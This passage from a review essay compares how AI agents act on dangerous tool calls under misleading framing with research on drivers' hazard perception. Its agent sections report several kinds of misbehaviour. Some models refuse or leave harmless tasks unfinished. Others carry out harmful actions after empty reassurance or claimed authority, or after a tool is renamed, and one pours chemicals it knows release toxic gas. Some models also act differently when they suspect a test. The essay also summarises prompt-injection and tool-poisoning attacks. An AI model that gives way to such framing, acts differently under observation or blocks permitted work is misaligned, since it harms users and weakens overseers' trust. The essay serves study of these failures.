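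The third row is the difficult one because a manager's word is evidence and is usually true. But checking takes little effort, and the assistant can't undo the deletion if the manager is wrong. Waghmare and Sufi build such a check into their classes, so a saved copy lowers an action's class only if the software confirms the copy before the call.

A model can pass a framing test by ignoring everything, so it also needs a test with facts that matter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, wrote 300 pairs of scenarios that share the task, the history and the proposed call but differ in one fact, such as whether a policy permits a transfer. They measured how far that fact moved each model's verdict and how far it moved its next action, in percentage points:

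| Model | Verdict | Next action | Next action, facts about effects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 42.0 | 40.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 40.1 | 30.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 37.7 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.8 | 19.6 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The last column covers facts about the object or the consequences of the action, which come closest to reversibility. GLM made the proposed call in 100% of the safe scenarios and 98.3% of the unsafe ones, so its actions would look almost perfectly robust to misleading wording, but only because they hardly depend on anything. When the prompt presented the choice as a checkpoint decision instead of an ordinary next step, the facts changed every model's actions more, by 8.4 to 29.3 points.

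### Tool names and descriptions

An agent's interpretation of a tool often matters because no other check would stop a destructive action. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that 90% of destructive Model Context Protocol tools run without confirmation by the server.

*Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) changed the names and descriptions of tools in three existing benchmarks, but not the attacks or the scoring. It measured the agents' actions, not their judgments. The first benchmark, Agent Security Bench, gives the agent a malicious tool whose name usually mentions an attack openly. Replacing these names with bland administrative ones raised the share of runs in which the agent called the tool without refusing from 36.7% to 48.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% for Claude Haiku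 4.5. Rewriting only the descriptions had no clear effect on this measure.

The new names may also have misled the agents about what the tools were for. When the researchers tried to find neutral names that still described the same function, they found them for only ten tools and dropped the experiment. So an agent that called a renamed tool may have correctly judged the action that the name suggested. This is still a risk in practice, because an attacker who supplies a tool also chooses its name.

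The second benchmark, MCPTox, hides a malicious instruction in the description of a tool with a neutral name. Giving the tool a threatening name lowered the attack's success rate from 32.0% to 21.0% for GPT-5-mini and from 9.0% to 4.9% for Haiku. The 11-point drop for GPT-5-mini is weak evidence that the threatening words made it careful, because a harmless name with the same length and format lowered the rate by 8.5 points. Run-to-run variation may also explain part of the drops, since two sets of runs with identical prompts differed by about two points.

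A tool's name can also mislead an agent about whose tool it is calling. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) tested five agent programs and found that agents most often chose a tool from the wrong provider when that tool had exactly the expected name, a description that fitted the task, and compatible inputs.

An agent that checks before acting can still be misled if the check is unreliable. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that agents adopt inaccurate results from web searches, other models and code runners, and that labelling a result's source and reliability reduces this only modestly. An assistant that looks for a backup of clients_2019 could therefore be wrong about whether one exists, even if it checks carefully.

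### Authority, urgency and reassurance

Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, put 52 harmful requests into six Korean wordings and gave them to three Qwen3 models, three times each. Without tools, a keyword scorer found no unsafe answers under any wording. With tools, some runs broke the safety rules:

| Wording | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
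| The request comes from a superior | 1.9% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| The user will take responsibility | 0.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| The request is urgent | 5.8% | 10.3% | 15.4% |

The framing that looks most dangerous, urgency, was tested with wording that also instructed the agent to leave procedural checks for later. The agent's description of its environment included a label for the type of wording. Kim removed the instruction and compared the urgent version with a calm opening of similar length. Violations were still more frequent under urgency in all three models (7.7% against 2.6%, 5.1% against 1.9% and 8.3% against 6.4%), but none of the differences was statistically significant.

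In a similar comparison, a claim of authority raised Qwen3-32B's average violation rate by only 0.6 points. But the rate rose for ten tasks and fell for seven, so the small average change hides opposite shifts in individual tasks. Some of those shifts are due to chance, because each task had only three runs.

Stronger models can still drop a refusal when reassured. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models ordinary instructions in dangerous scenes. One instruction was to put everything that needs to stay cold into a fridge, when one item was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was only for reagents. If a model declined, a scripted operator replied up to three times, first reassuring it, then claiming authority, then repeating the request. The replies contained no new information about the hazard.

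GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never gave way in 1,131 episodes with such replies, but Claude Fable 5.2 did. When Fable controlled a simulated robot, it carried out the dangerous instruction straight away in only two of 220 episodes, but in 54 more it first declined and then gave way after an empty reassurance. It plainly recognised these dangers, since it had flagged the hazard in all but one of its unsafe episodes across the study.

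Across the models, 74% of the reversals came after the first reply, which offered reassurance, and 20% came after the claim of authority. The reassurance always came first, so the claim of authority reached only the models that had not reversed after the reassurance. The difference therefore doesn't show that reassurance is more persuasive than authority.

Claimed authority doesn't always increase violations. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of baseline runs and in fewer than half of the runs that included a claim of authority. The rate was higher than both in ambiguous scenarios (85%) and complex ones (82%). In the same scenarios without tools, the model never gave unsafe advice.

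Resistance to one kind of deception may be a poor predictor of resistance to another. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fabricated authority in 26 of 60 runs, compared with none for Claude Opus 4.6 and one for GPT-5.4. But when the task was to protect a secret, Opus failed in 30 of 60 runs and Gemini in three. A single robustness score for either model would hide how much its resistance varies with the kind of deception.

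Models sometimes break a rule less often when a user asks them to than when nobody does. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on 828 financial decisions. The pressure to break a rule came from the user, from another person in the scenario, or only from a performance target. One rule capped a portfolio's holdings of a risky asset. No model exceeded the cap when the user asked outright. When there was only a target for returns, two models exceeded the cap in 92% and 94% of the cases in which they acted, and two others did so in more than 30%. A request to exceed the cap draws attention to it, whereas a model given only a target has to notice the conflict by itself. Across all the decisions, however, most models broke rules more often when the user asked.

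### What changes when a model has tools

Access to tools is part of the framing, since the same request can arrive in a plain chat or in a session where the model can act. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) examines the first decision that tools introduce, whether to call one. Seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters received 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool to fetch it. They fetched the page for 8% to 90% of the requests, depending on the model. When asked only to summarise the same page, they fetched it in 95% to 100% of cases.

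On average, 74.5% of the answers that followed a fetch were harmful. Fetching may not have caused the harm, because models may fetch pages mainly for requests they are already willing to fulfil. Answers given without a fetch can also be harmful. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but it answered many others from memory, and 67.2% of its answers overall were harmful.

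Nawal and colleagues also split 147 of the requests into a topic, an operation such as explaining how to produce something, and a degree of detail. Replacing the operation with a neutral phrase changed the fetch rate by 19 points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. When they kept the topic but gave the user a protective or educational goal, six of the seven models fetched the page almost every time. This is encouraging because a request's purpose should affect whether a model fetches the page, though some of the effect may still come from particular verbs.

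In a third of the harmful requests where the model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. The model hadn't seen the page yet, so the page's contents can't have caused the refusal, an explanation that *Mind the GAP* left open for many of its conflicting runs. Adding a safety warning, a tool description that discouraged unsafe use, or both lowered the fetch rate by 14.2 points on average. With both, models still fetched the page for 6% to 72% of the harmful requests. The tool only reads, so these results may not apply to deletions or payments.

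Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared requests with and without tools more directly. Each harmful request came as a plain chat message, as a request to an agent with tools, and as a request to the same agent with added pressure. Among the requests that a model refused in chat, this is the share that led to an unsafe call:

| Model | With tools | With tools and pressure |
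|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The pressure added little for most models, and the larger change came with the move from chat to tools. But the versions with tools also mentioned specific tools, so the wording changed along with the access. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the share for all five models, from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

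These are mostly small or older models. Alt repeated each scene in six formats, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm, with the same information about the hazard in each. Dangerous actions rose from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and from 14% to 47% on average. The three closed models, Fable 5.2 and the two GPT models, showed no measurable increase, so giving a model control doesn't inevitably produce this gap. But *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) found that all the leading image-and-text models tested, both open and closed, refused harmful requests less reliably when they used tools such as zooming.

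### Planted instructions, from AgentDojo to current models

The 2024 benchmark AgentDojo gives agents ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, and plants an instruction in something the agent reads. An attack succeeds if the planted action takes effect. The same tasks without planted text serve as the control.

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the model and the setting. *Kairos* (2026) reports that attacks on an undefended GPT-4.1 succeed 47.0% of the time on average, from 21.4% in travel to 88.6% in Slack. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports no successes in 20 banking cases for either of two current models, one of them Gemini 3 Flash, but with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as about 17%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a US government evaluation based on AgentDojo, in which DeepSeek R1-0528 attempted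 three kinds of malicious action in 37% to 49% of runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 averaged 3% or 4%.

A model that resists a fixed set of attacks may still fail on others. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a larger test by the security company Gray Swan, with 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Every model complied with some attempts, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest rate so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. *Bounded Agents* also cites the TRAP benchmark, where rates ranged from 13% to 43% across six frontier models.

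None of these scores directly measures whether a model represents consequences. An agent that makes a payment that a planted instruction calls for may know that it can't get the money back but believe that the user wants it sent.

AgentHarm, another early benchmark, tests models on open requests for harmful tasks such as fraud and harassment. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) gives recent refusal rates of 84.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 95.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first is based on harmful tool calls and the second on a keyword search of chat replies. Kim's results on requests adapted from AgentHarm show how much this difference in measurement can matter. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

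### Harmless actions that look dangerous

An agent can also refuse a harmless action because it looks dangerous. Some of these refusals start with misjudging the action. *When Neither Side Confirms* compared labels from language models and human annotators. Whenever they disagreed about whether a tool was destructive, the models had labeled it destructive, while the annotators considered its action reversible or harmless.

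The two models that never gave way to the operator also failed most often to do harmless work. Alt paired each dangerous scene with a harmless version, for example with sterile liquid in place of the bacterial culture. With the robot arm, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20% of the harmless tasks unfinished and GPT-6 Astra 28%, compared with 9% to 12% for the other four models. These two models often stopped to ask how to dispose of a harmless liquid. The simulator caused some of the unfinished tasks, since 37% of them across all models followed a failed movement. Still, every model either acted dangerously in at least a quarter of the hazardous scenes or left at least a fifth of the harmless ones unfinished.

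*SEAM* (2026) found the same trade-off in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The closed models did far less harm than the others, but three of the five completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the matching harmless tasks.

Wording can affect harmless tasks more than harmful ones. In Kim's study, Qwen3-8B completed 11.5% of the harmless tasks when the request was neutral and 94.2% when the user offered to take responsibility. For harmful requests, its rate of violations never varied by more than 5.8 points. Kim counted completed tasks, not refusals, so the model may have failed many of the neutral tasks without refusing them. Even so, testing only the harmful requests would have missed the largest effect in the study.

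Added safeguards can make agents complete fewer harmless tasks. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports that agents without safeguards rarely refuse AgentHarm's harmless tasks, and that every safeguard tested raised refusals substantially. In *Kairos*, a detector for planted instructions cut successful attacks on GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 9.5%, but task completion in runs without attacks also fell, from 82.7% to 40.1%.

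### Whether reasoning and capability help

Reasoning before acting seems to greatly reduce harmful actions when the danger is visible but nobody mentions it. In *SEAM*, the open and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of tasks without reasoning and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it. They completed nearly all the matching harmless tasks, so they weren't simply refusing more. For the closed models, stating the hazard plainly removed the little harm that remained.

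The evidence is thinner under misleading framing. Kim compared Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning on 20 tasks. Violations fell from two to none under urgency and rose from one to two under claimed authority, but these counts are too small to support any conclusion.

An agent can also use its reasoning to excuse a harmful action. In one of Alt's episodes, DeepSeek recognised that mixing two liquids would release a toxic gas, but decided to pour them anyway and planned to mention the gas in its report. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that justify breaking safety rules as a necessary compromise for the user.

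Greater capability doesn't guarantee that a model's judgment will hold under misleading framing. GPT-5.4 broke the financial rules in 10.7% of its decisions, compared with roughly a quarter for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. But in Kim's study the largest Qwen model had the most violations, and in Gupta and colleagues' study the gap between chat and tools didn't follow model size. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, both among the strongest models available, responded to the same reassurance in opposite ways. Differences in training probably matter more here than capability.

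### Claims and suspicions that it is only a test

Suppose the manager says that clients_2019 is a copy made for testing. If that is true, deleting it is harmless, and the assistant's answer should change. If it is false, the claim is just another reassurance, and the assistant should check whether anything still uses the database. No published study appears to have tested the effect of such a false claim while holding everything else fixed. The UK AI Security Institute's replay comes closest, but it added true statements that the target was real.

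A model may also suspect a test without anyone suggesting it, which can distort all the results above. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that such a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. Both occur in Alt's results. DeepSeek acted dangerously in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested a test and in 39% of the others, though the two groups may have differed in how obvious the hazard was. But in one episode, it guessed that the evaluators wanted the dangerous action and carried it out.

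More realistic tests make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that signs of this suspicion in GPT-5.2 were much more common in traditional evaluations than in real use, while simulated deployments came within a factor of 2.6 of real use on each measure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the environment, which better software can reduce, from suspicion caused by the task, which may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to a model.

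If a model suspects it is being tested equally in both versions of a scenario, the effect of that suspicion might largely cancel out in a framing test. Wording that changes the level of suspicion would confound the comparison. A tool whose name makes an attack obvious may look like part of a test, so the renamed tools in Agent Security Bench could have raised the attack rate by making the danger less obvious, by making the test less obvious, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers could measure suspicion under each wording and compare only the pairs in which it stays the same.

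## How people learn to notice hazards and why they miss them

People misjudge dangers too, and psychologists have studied for decades how people learn to notice them. Much of this research concerns drivers, because new drivers crash often enough for researchers to compare crash rates. Researchers mainly test hazard perception, the skill of noticing and anticipating a dangerous situation early enough to respond. A driver may miss a cue, see it but think it harmless, or recognise the danger but respond too late.

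### What the hazard perception test measures

Learner drivers in Great Britain must pass a hazard perception test before they can take a driving test on the road. According to the government's guide, *Hazard perception test*, candidates watch 14 video clips of everyday road scenes. The clips contain 15 "developing hazards", meaning things that would make a driver change speed or direction. A parked car doesn't count, but it becomes a developing hazard when its indicator flashes and it starts to pull out.

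Candidates click a mouse when they see a hazard developing. They earn up to five points for each hazard, with more for an earlier click, and *Pass mark and test result* gives the pass mark as 44 out of 75. Candidates don't lose points for a wrong click, but they score nothing if they click continuously or in a pattern.

The test rewards anticipation more than fast reflexes. TRL, a British transport research organisation that helped to develop such tests, gives an example in which the viewer is approaching a parked car as a cyclist comes round a bend towards them. A car then appears behind the cyclist, and it will have to swing out to pass the cyclist just as the viewer reaches the parked car. An experienced driver might click when the cyclist first comes into view. Once the oncoming car has swung out, even a very quick click is too late to be useful.

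A click alone doesn't show what the viewer noticed, so some versions of the hazard perception test ask viewers to click on the road user they expect to cause trouble, as in *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers’ hazard perception*. The timing of a click is also ambiguous, because two people may see the same thing at the same moment but differ in how dangerous it has to look before they click.

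Another variant avoids the timing problem by stopping the film. In Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, the screen went black just as a hazard began to develop. Viewers then wrote down what the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next, for up to two points per answer. They also took an ordinary clicking test. The 54 novices had at most two years of driving experience, and the 47 experienced drivers had at least three:

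| Measure | Novices | Experienced drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Total prediction score (out of 6) | 3.44 | 4.65 |
| "What happens next?" (out of 2) | 0.88 | 1.40 |
| Response time when clicking | 1.94 s | 1.69 s |

The difference between the groups accounted for 45% of the variance in prediction scores but only 8% of the variance in response times, so the prediction test separated the groups much better. However, the experienced drivers were nearly ten years older on average. When the analysis adjusted for age, sex and education, experience accounted for about 9% of the variance in prediction scores, so age may explain much of the original gap.

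### Seeing, judging and responding

*Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving* (Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro, 2023) describes a framework that divides the driver's task into four steps. The driver detects a hazard or a cue, works out whether it is dangerous, chooses a response and carries it out.

Novice drivers often fall behind experienced drivers after detecting a hazard. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* (Sun and Hua, 2019) cites several video studies in which young novices detected hazards about as early as experienced drivers. In other studies, novices took longer to respond once they had seen the hazard. One explanation is that they need more evidence before they call a situation dangerous. One study measured this threshold separately from the ability to tell hazards from harmless scenes, and found that it was higher in untrained novices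 than in trained novices or experienced drivers.

Sun and Hua's own experiment compared 40 novices with 35 experienced drivers on 24 hazards shown in video clips. Half the hazards, such as a car signalling to change lanes, stayed fully visible as they developed. The other half, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of a stopped bus, were hidden at first. The drivers clicked when they noticed each hazard, then watched the clip again and rated the hazard's risk from 1 to 5.

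In Sun and Hua's study, experienced drivers responded to more hazards than novices, responded faster and gave higher risk ratings. But part of the speed difference comes from the scoring. Sun and Hua scored each missed hazard as a very slow response (the average time plus three standard deviations), so novices' extra misses also made them look slower.

Drivers rated the hidden hazards as more dangerous than the visible ones but responded to them later. Experienced drivers who gave the hidden hazards higher ratings tended to respond to them faster (a correlation of −0.36 between rating and response time), but among novices there was no measurable relationship (0.10). The novices' result resembles the gap between judgment and action in language models. However, the groups were small, and the drivers gave their ratings after a second viewing, when they had more time to think. Sun and Hua cite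 another study that limited viewing time by briefly blacking out the screen, and in that study novices' ratings did not differ significantly from those of experienced drivers.

People can also notice a hazard but not take it seriously enough. Wu and colleagues cite two studies in which drivers with repeated traffic offences detected hazards well but underestimated the risk and drove less cautiously than other drivers.

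The gap between novand experienced drivers varies widely. In *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers* (Gharib, Zare-Sadeghi and colleagues, 2020), men watched 35 clips in a brain scanner. The 15 novices missed 39.7% of the hazards and took 3.58 seconds to respond, while the 16 experienced drivers missed 11.4% and took 1.32 seconds. The experienced group was almost 20 years older, so age may have contributed here too.

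Some studies find no gap between novice and experienced drivers. In a comparison of British and Malaysian drivers that Wu and colleagues cite, the clicking test was worse at separating the two groups in Malaysia. Their explanation is that drivers who meet hazards every day stop treating them as remarkable, so they may see a hazard but not think it worth a click.

### Precursors

Even when novice drivers see a hazard as early as experienced drivers do, they may miss the signs that came before it. *Game-based situation awareness training for child and adult cyclists* (Lehtonen, Airaksinen and colleagues, 2017) summarises eye-tracking research showing that experienced drivers look at more of these signs, sooner and for longer. Novices tend to fix on whatever is new, unusual or complicated.

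A precursor is a visible cue that a hazard may soon develop. The psychologist David Crundall and colleagues distinguish behavioural from environmental precursors. A child walking towards the kerb is a behavioural precursor, because the driver can already see the person who may become the hazard and has to predict what that person will do. A parked van is an environmental precursor, because a child might be behind it. The van itself is harmless, so the driver has to know why it is worth checking.

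To test how early drivers can use precursors to predict a hazard, Crundall stopped films at three points. *A First Step toward the Understanding of Implicit Learning of Hazard Anticipation* (Tagliabue, Gianfranchi and Sarlo, 2017) describes one scene in which the earliest version ended as a pedestrian's head appeared above a parked car near a crossing. The next ended with the pedestrian moving towards the crossing, and the last ended after the pedestrian had begun to cross. Experienced drivers predicted the hazard better than novices at all three points, including the earliest, which came about 1.25 seconds before the hazard.

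However, looking in the right places may not be enough. Tagliabue and colleagues cite a study that compared police drivers with ordinary drivers of the same age and experience, using films shot from a police car. Both groups scanned the road more widely than novices, but only the police drivers had more frequent skin conductance responses (small changes in sweating that accompany emotional arousal), so the scenes seem to have alarmed them more often.

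### How people learn the cues

Much of this learning happens without instruction. Theeuwes (2021), in *Self-explaining roads*, compares it to knowing where to find a knife in a stranger's kitchen. People who have used many kitchens have learned where things are usually kept, and drivers learn in the same way where to expect things on roads. In one experiment, experienced drivers searched pictures of road scenes for an object such as a cyclist. They found it faster and more accurately in a usual place, such as a cycle path, than in an unusual one, such as an expressway. When it was in an unusual place, they often said it wasn't there.

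This learning is fast at first. TRL describes a survey by McCartt and colleagues of 911 US high-school students, whose crash rate fell from 3.2 per 10,000 miles over their first 250 miles with a licence to about 0.7 by the time they had driven 1,000 miles. In a separate study by Kinnear and colleagues, drivers who had driven more than 1,000 miles began to show skin conductance responses to developing hazards much like those of experienced drivers. These findings fit the idea that drivers build up a store of remembered situations, but neither study shows that the earlier bodily response caused the drop in crashes.

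Feedback can speed up learning. Tagliabue and colleagues had 16 inexperienced drivers ride a moped simulator through 39 risky scenes, then repeat them a week later. In the second session, the riders had fewer accidents and their skin responses came earlier. The scenes were identical and the study had no untrained comparison group, so the riders may have improved only because they remembered where the hazards were.

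Lehtonen and colleagues turned feedback into a game for 36 children and 22 adults. A video filmed from a bicycle stopped suddenly, a mask covered the picture, and players chose which of two or three marked places held another road user or something that could hide one. The game then revealed the answers and awarded points:

| | Player selects the place | Player leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible hazard there | +5 | −5 |
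| Nothing there | 0 | +1 |

With these rewards, selecting a place is worthwhile whenever the chance of a possible hazard there is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the game teaches caution as well as perception. Both age groups became more accurate as they played, but this could be because they distinguished hazards better or because they became more willing to select places. Most of the places held a possible hazard, so selecting more of them at random would also have raised accuracy. In an earlier version of the game, players became faster without getting better at telling hazards from harmless places.

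In commentary training, trainees describe aloud what they see and what might happen. According to Tagliabue and colleagues, video training works better when trainees do this and receive feedback, because they become more aware of the hazards and of their own ability to detect them. Simulators can also let trainees make mistakes and experience the results. In an earlier moped study, riders had stronger skin responses in scenes that ended in an accident, although a strong reaction doesn't guarantee lasting learning.

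### From the test to the road

Trainees may do well on a test without driving more safely. TRL reviewed decades of research on traditional driver education and concluded that it had not reduced new drivers' crashes. One likely reason is that skills transfer poorly between settings. A learner who practised in daylight with an instructor may later drive friends home at night in an unfamiliar town. In one analysis that TRL cites, learners who had practised more in busy town centres went longer before their first crash.

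Hazard training transfers better by some measures. *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016) summarises earlier trials of a computer course called RAPT. Trainees see photographs taken from a driver's seat and click where they would look. If they miss the hazard, the course shows them the explanation and photographs again. In a later road test, trained drivers looked at the right place 64.4% of the time and untrained drivers 37.3%. In a simulator, the figures were 77.4% and 40.0%.

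Evidence on how long the effects of hazard training last is mixed. The benefits of RAPT lasted at least a week, and in a field evaluation by Taylor and colleagues, drivers kept skills from hazard training for up to a year. But the effect of a different programme on drivers' scanning faded over time.

To find out whether RAPT prevents crashes, Thomas and colleagues recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test at six California licensing offices. Each office alternated weekly between giving drivers the full course and giving them only its opening test. The average trainee identified 2.0 of the nine hazards before training and 6.8 afterwards. These scores may overstate the improvement, because the final test reused the same nine scenes and the comparison group never took it.

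Official records for the following year showed no overall effect on crashes. The effect did differ significantly between the sexes:

| Drivers | Crashes per 100 drivers, untrained | Crashes per 100 drivers, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Male, 16 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Male, 17 | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| Male, 18 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Female, 16 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Female, 17 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Female, 18 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

Trained male drivers had 23.7% fewer crashes, while trained female drivers had 10.7% more, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The result for male drivers is encouraging but weak evidence for the course, because nobody has explained why it would help only them, and trainees who scored higher or improved more did not crash less.

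The evidence for the British test is more favourable but comes from a less rigorous design. The test became part of the theory test in November 2002, while researchers were surveying successive groups of learners. According to TRL, they estimated that the change reduced first-year crashes on public roads by 11.3%, excluding low-speed ones. For crashes in which the driver accepted some blame, the estimate was 17.4%. The true reductions could plausibly be as low as 0.3% and 3%, respectively. Learners weren't randomly assigned to take the test, and *Cohort II*, the report on these surveys, warns that its associations aren't necessarily causal.

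Test scores do help predict who will crash. In the same British data, the highest scorers had an estimated 15.6% fewer crashes for which they accepted some blame than the lowest scorers. *Visual motion sensitivity and driving performance and safety*, a review, cites studies that link slow responses on such tests to past and later crashes, and to heavy braking in everyday driving. *Identifying Interactive Factors That May Increase Crash Risk* cites a larger difference, a doubled crash risk among drivers who fail the test. Scores can predict crashes even if training to raise them doesn't prevent crashes, for example if careful people both score higher and crash less.

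A more recent British trial, *Driver2020* (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024), did assign learners at random. It offered one group three online hazard perception modules of about 35 minutes each and another group nothing. The two groups reported almost the same number of crashes in their first year of driving. The trial was much smaller than planned, the pandemic disrupted it, and few learners engaged with the courses. To use invented figures, if a quarter of a group took a course that cut their crashes by 17%, crashes in the whole group would fall by only about 4%. The trial therefore suggests that offering voluntary training achieves little, but the training may still work for people who complete it.

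*A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes the plan for another randomised trial, in Pennsylvania, with 333 learners in each of three groups, one of which will receive online hazard training. At the crash rates in the California trial, each group would have only about 15 crashes in the planned six months of driving, so crash counts alone are unlikely to show whether the training reduces crashes.

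### Rare hazards

Hazards are much rarer in ordinary driving than in training tests, which makes them harder to notice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for a tool among other objects, in a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers then look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that there is no target. They also require more evidence before they report a target. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, people became slightly worse at telling targets from other objects when targets were rare, but the amount of evidence they required changed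 much more.

Signal detection theory shows why a higher threshold can seem sensible. Suppose each scene gives an observer an impression of danger, x. In harmless scenes, x varies around 0, and in dangerous ones it varies around d′, in both cases with a standard deviation of 1. The value of d′ measures how well the observer can tell the two apart. The observer reports a hazard whenever x is above a threshold λ. If hazards make up a share s of the scenes, the threshold that gives the fewest errors is

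λ = d′/2 + (1/d′) ln((1 − s)/s)

For an observer with a d′ of 2, this works out as follows:

| Scenes with a hazard | Best threshold | Hazards reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 2% | 2.9 | 17% | 0.2% |

The observer is equally perceptive in all three rows. At 2%, the threshold that gives the fewest errors misses most hazards. But the best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is, as with the classifiers that review tool calls. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 2% drops back to 1.0.

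*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) found that rarity led people to miss even the hazards that looked most dangerous. The study combined an earlier experiment, in which drivers missed rare hazards in road videos, with danger ratings of the same videos by 48 other drivers.

### Risks that go unpunished

Experience is a poor teacher when risky choices rarely lead to harm. Suppose a driver never checks to the right at a roundabout, and this causes a crash once in 5,000 times (an invented figure). The probability of getting away with it n times in a row is

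(1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ

About 86% of such drivers would go a year without a crash if they drove through two roundabouts a day. The habit also saves them a little effort on each trip, so they are regularly rewarded for it and almost never penalized.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared people who read the odds of gambles with people who learned them by trying each option as often as they liked. Those who learned by trying chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their odds warranted. One reason is that a small sample often contains no rare outcomes, so a person may not have seen the event that makes an option dangerous.

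Over their first three years of driving, British drivers in the surveys that TRL describes reported more and more speeding and other violations, while their crash risk fell. TRL distinguishes between driving skill, which is what a person can do, and driving style, which is what the person chooses to do. With practice, new drivers can apparently become better at handling traffic and also more willing to break its rules.

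### Repeated warnings

A warning can make up for inexperience, at least at first. Kerautret and colleagues put 36 drivers in a simulator where a car approached them in their own lane. When a phone alerted them first, drivers slowed down before the car appeared, and their heart rates later peaked lower than without the alert. Each driver met only a few such events, so the experiment didn't test what happens after hundreds of alerts.

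Warnings lose some of their effect very quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further viewings. This weakening response to a repeated stimulus is called habituation, and it can begin before a person has decided to ignore the warning. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

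People may also have good reason to respond less readily to a warning that is often wrong. Someone who knows there may be no hazard has to take time to check the road before responding. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, a warning sounded at the start of each hazard, and people responded in 0.28 seconds on average when every video contained a hazard and in 1.67 seconds when only half did. These figures come from separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed to the gap.

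Both processes may help explain why the paid testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved most of the dangerous commands. They had been approving routine requests, so the prompt was familiar and a dangerous command seemed unlikely. The result doesn't show how much each process contributed. Changing the look of the prompt might counter habituation, but it wouldn't make dangerous commands more common.

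### Workload and hazards in unexpected places

Experienced drivers know where hazards usually appear, which can also lead them to miss one somewhere else. Theeuwes describes a field study in which Räsänen and Summala filmed drivers' head movements at roundabouts in Finland, Sweden and Denmark as a cyclist working for the researchers approached. Drivers mostly looked left, where traffic normally comes from, whether or not anything was coming. When the cyclist came from the right, many never turned their heads, and these drivers typically failed to give way. In a simulator study that Theeuwes also cites, people drove the same route 24 times over four days and then failed to notice that an important road sign had changed.

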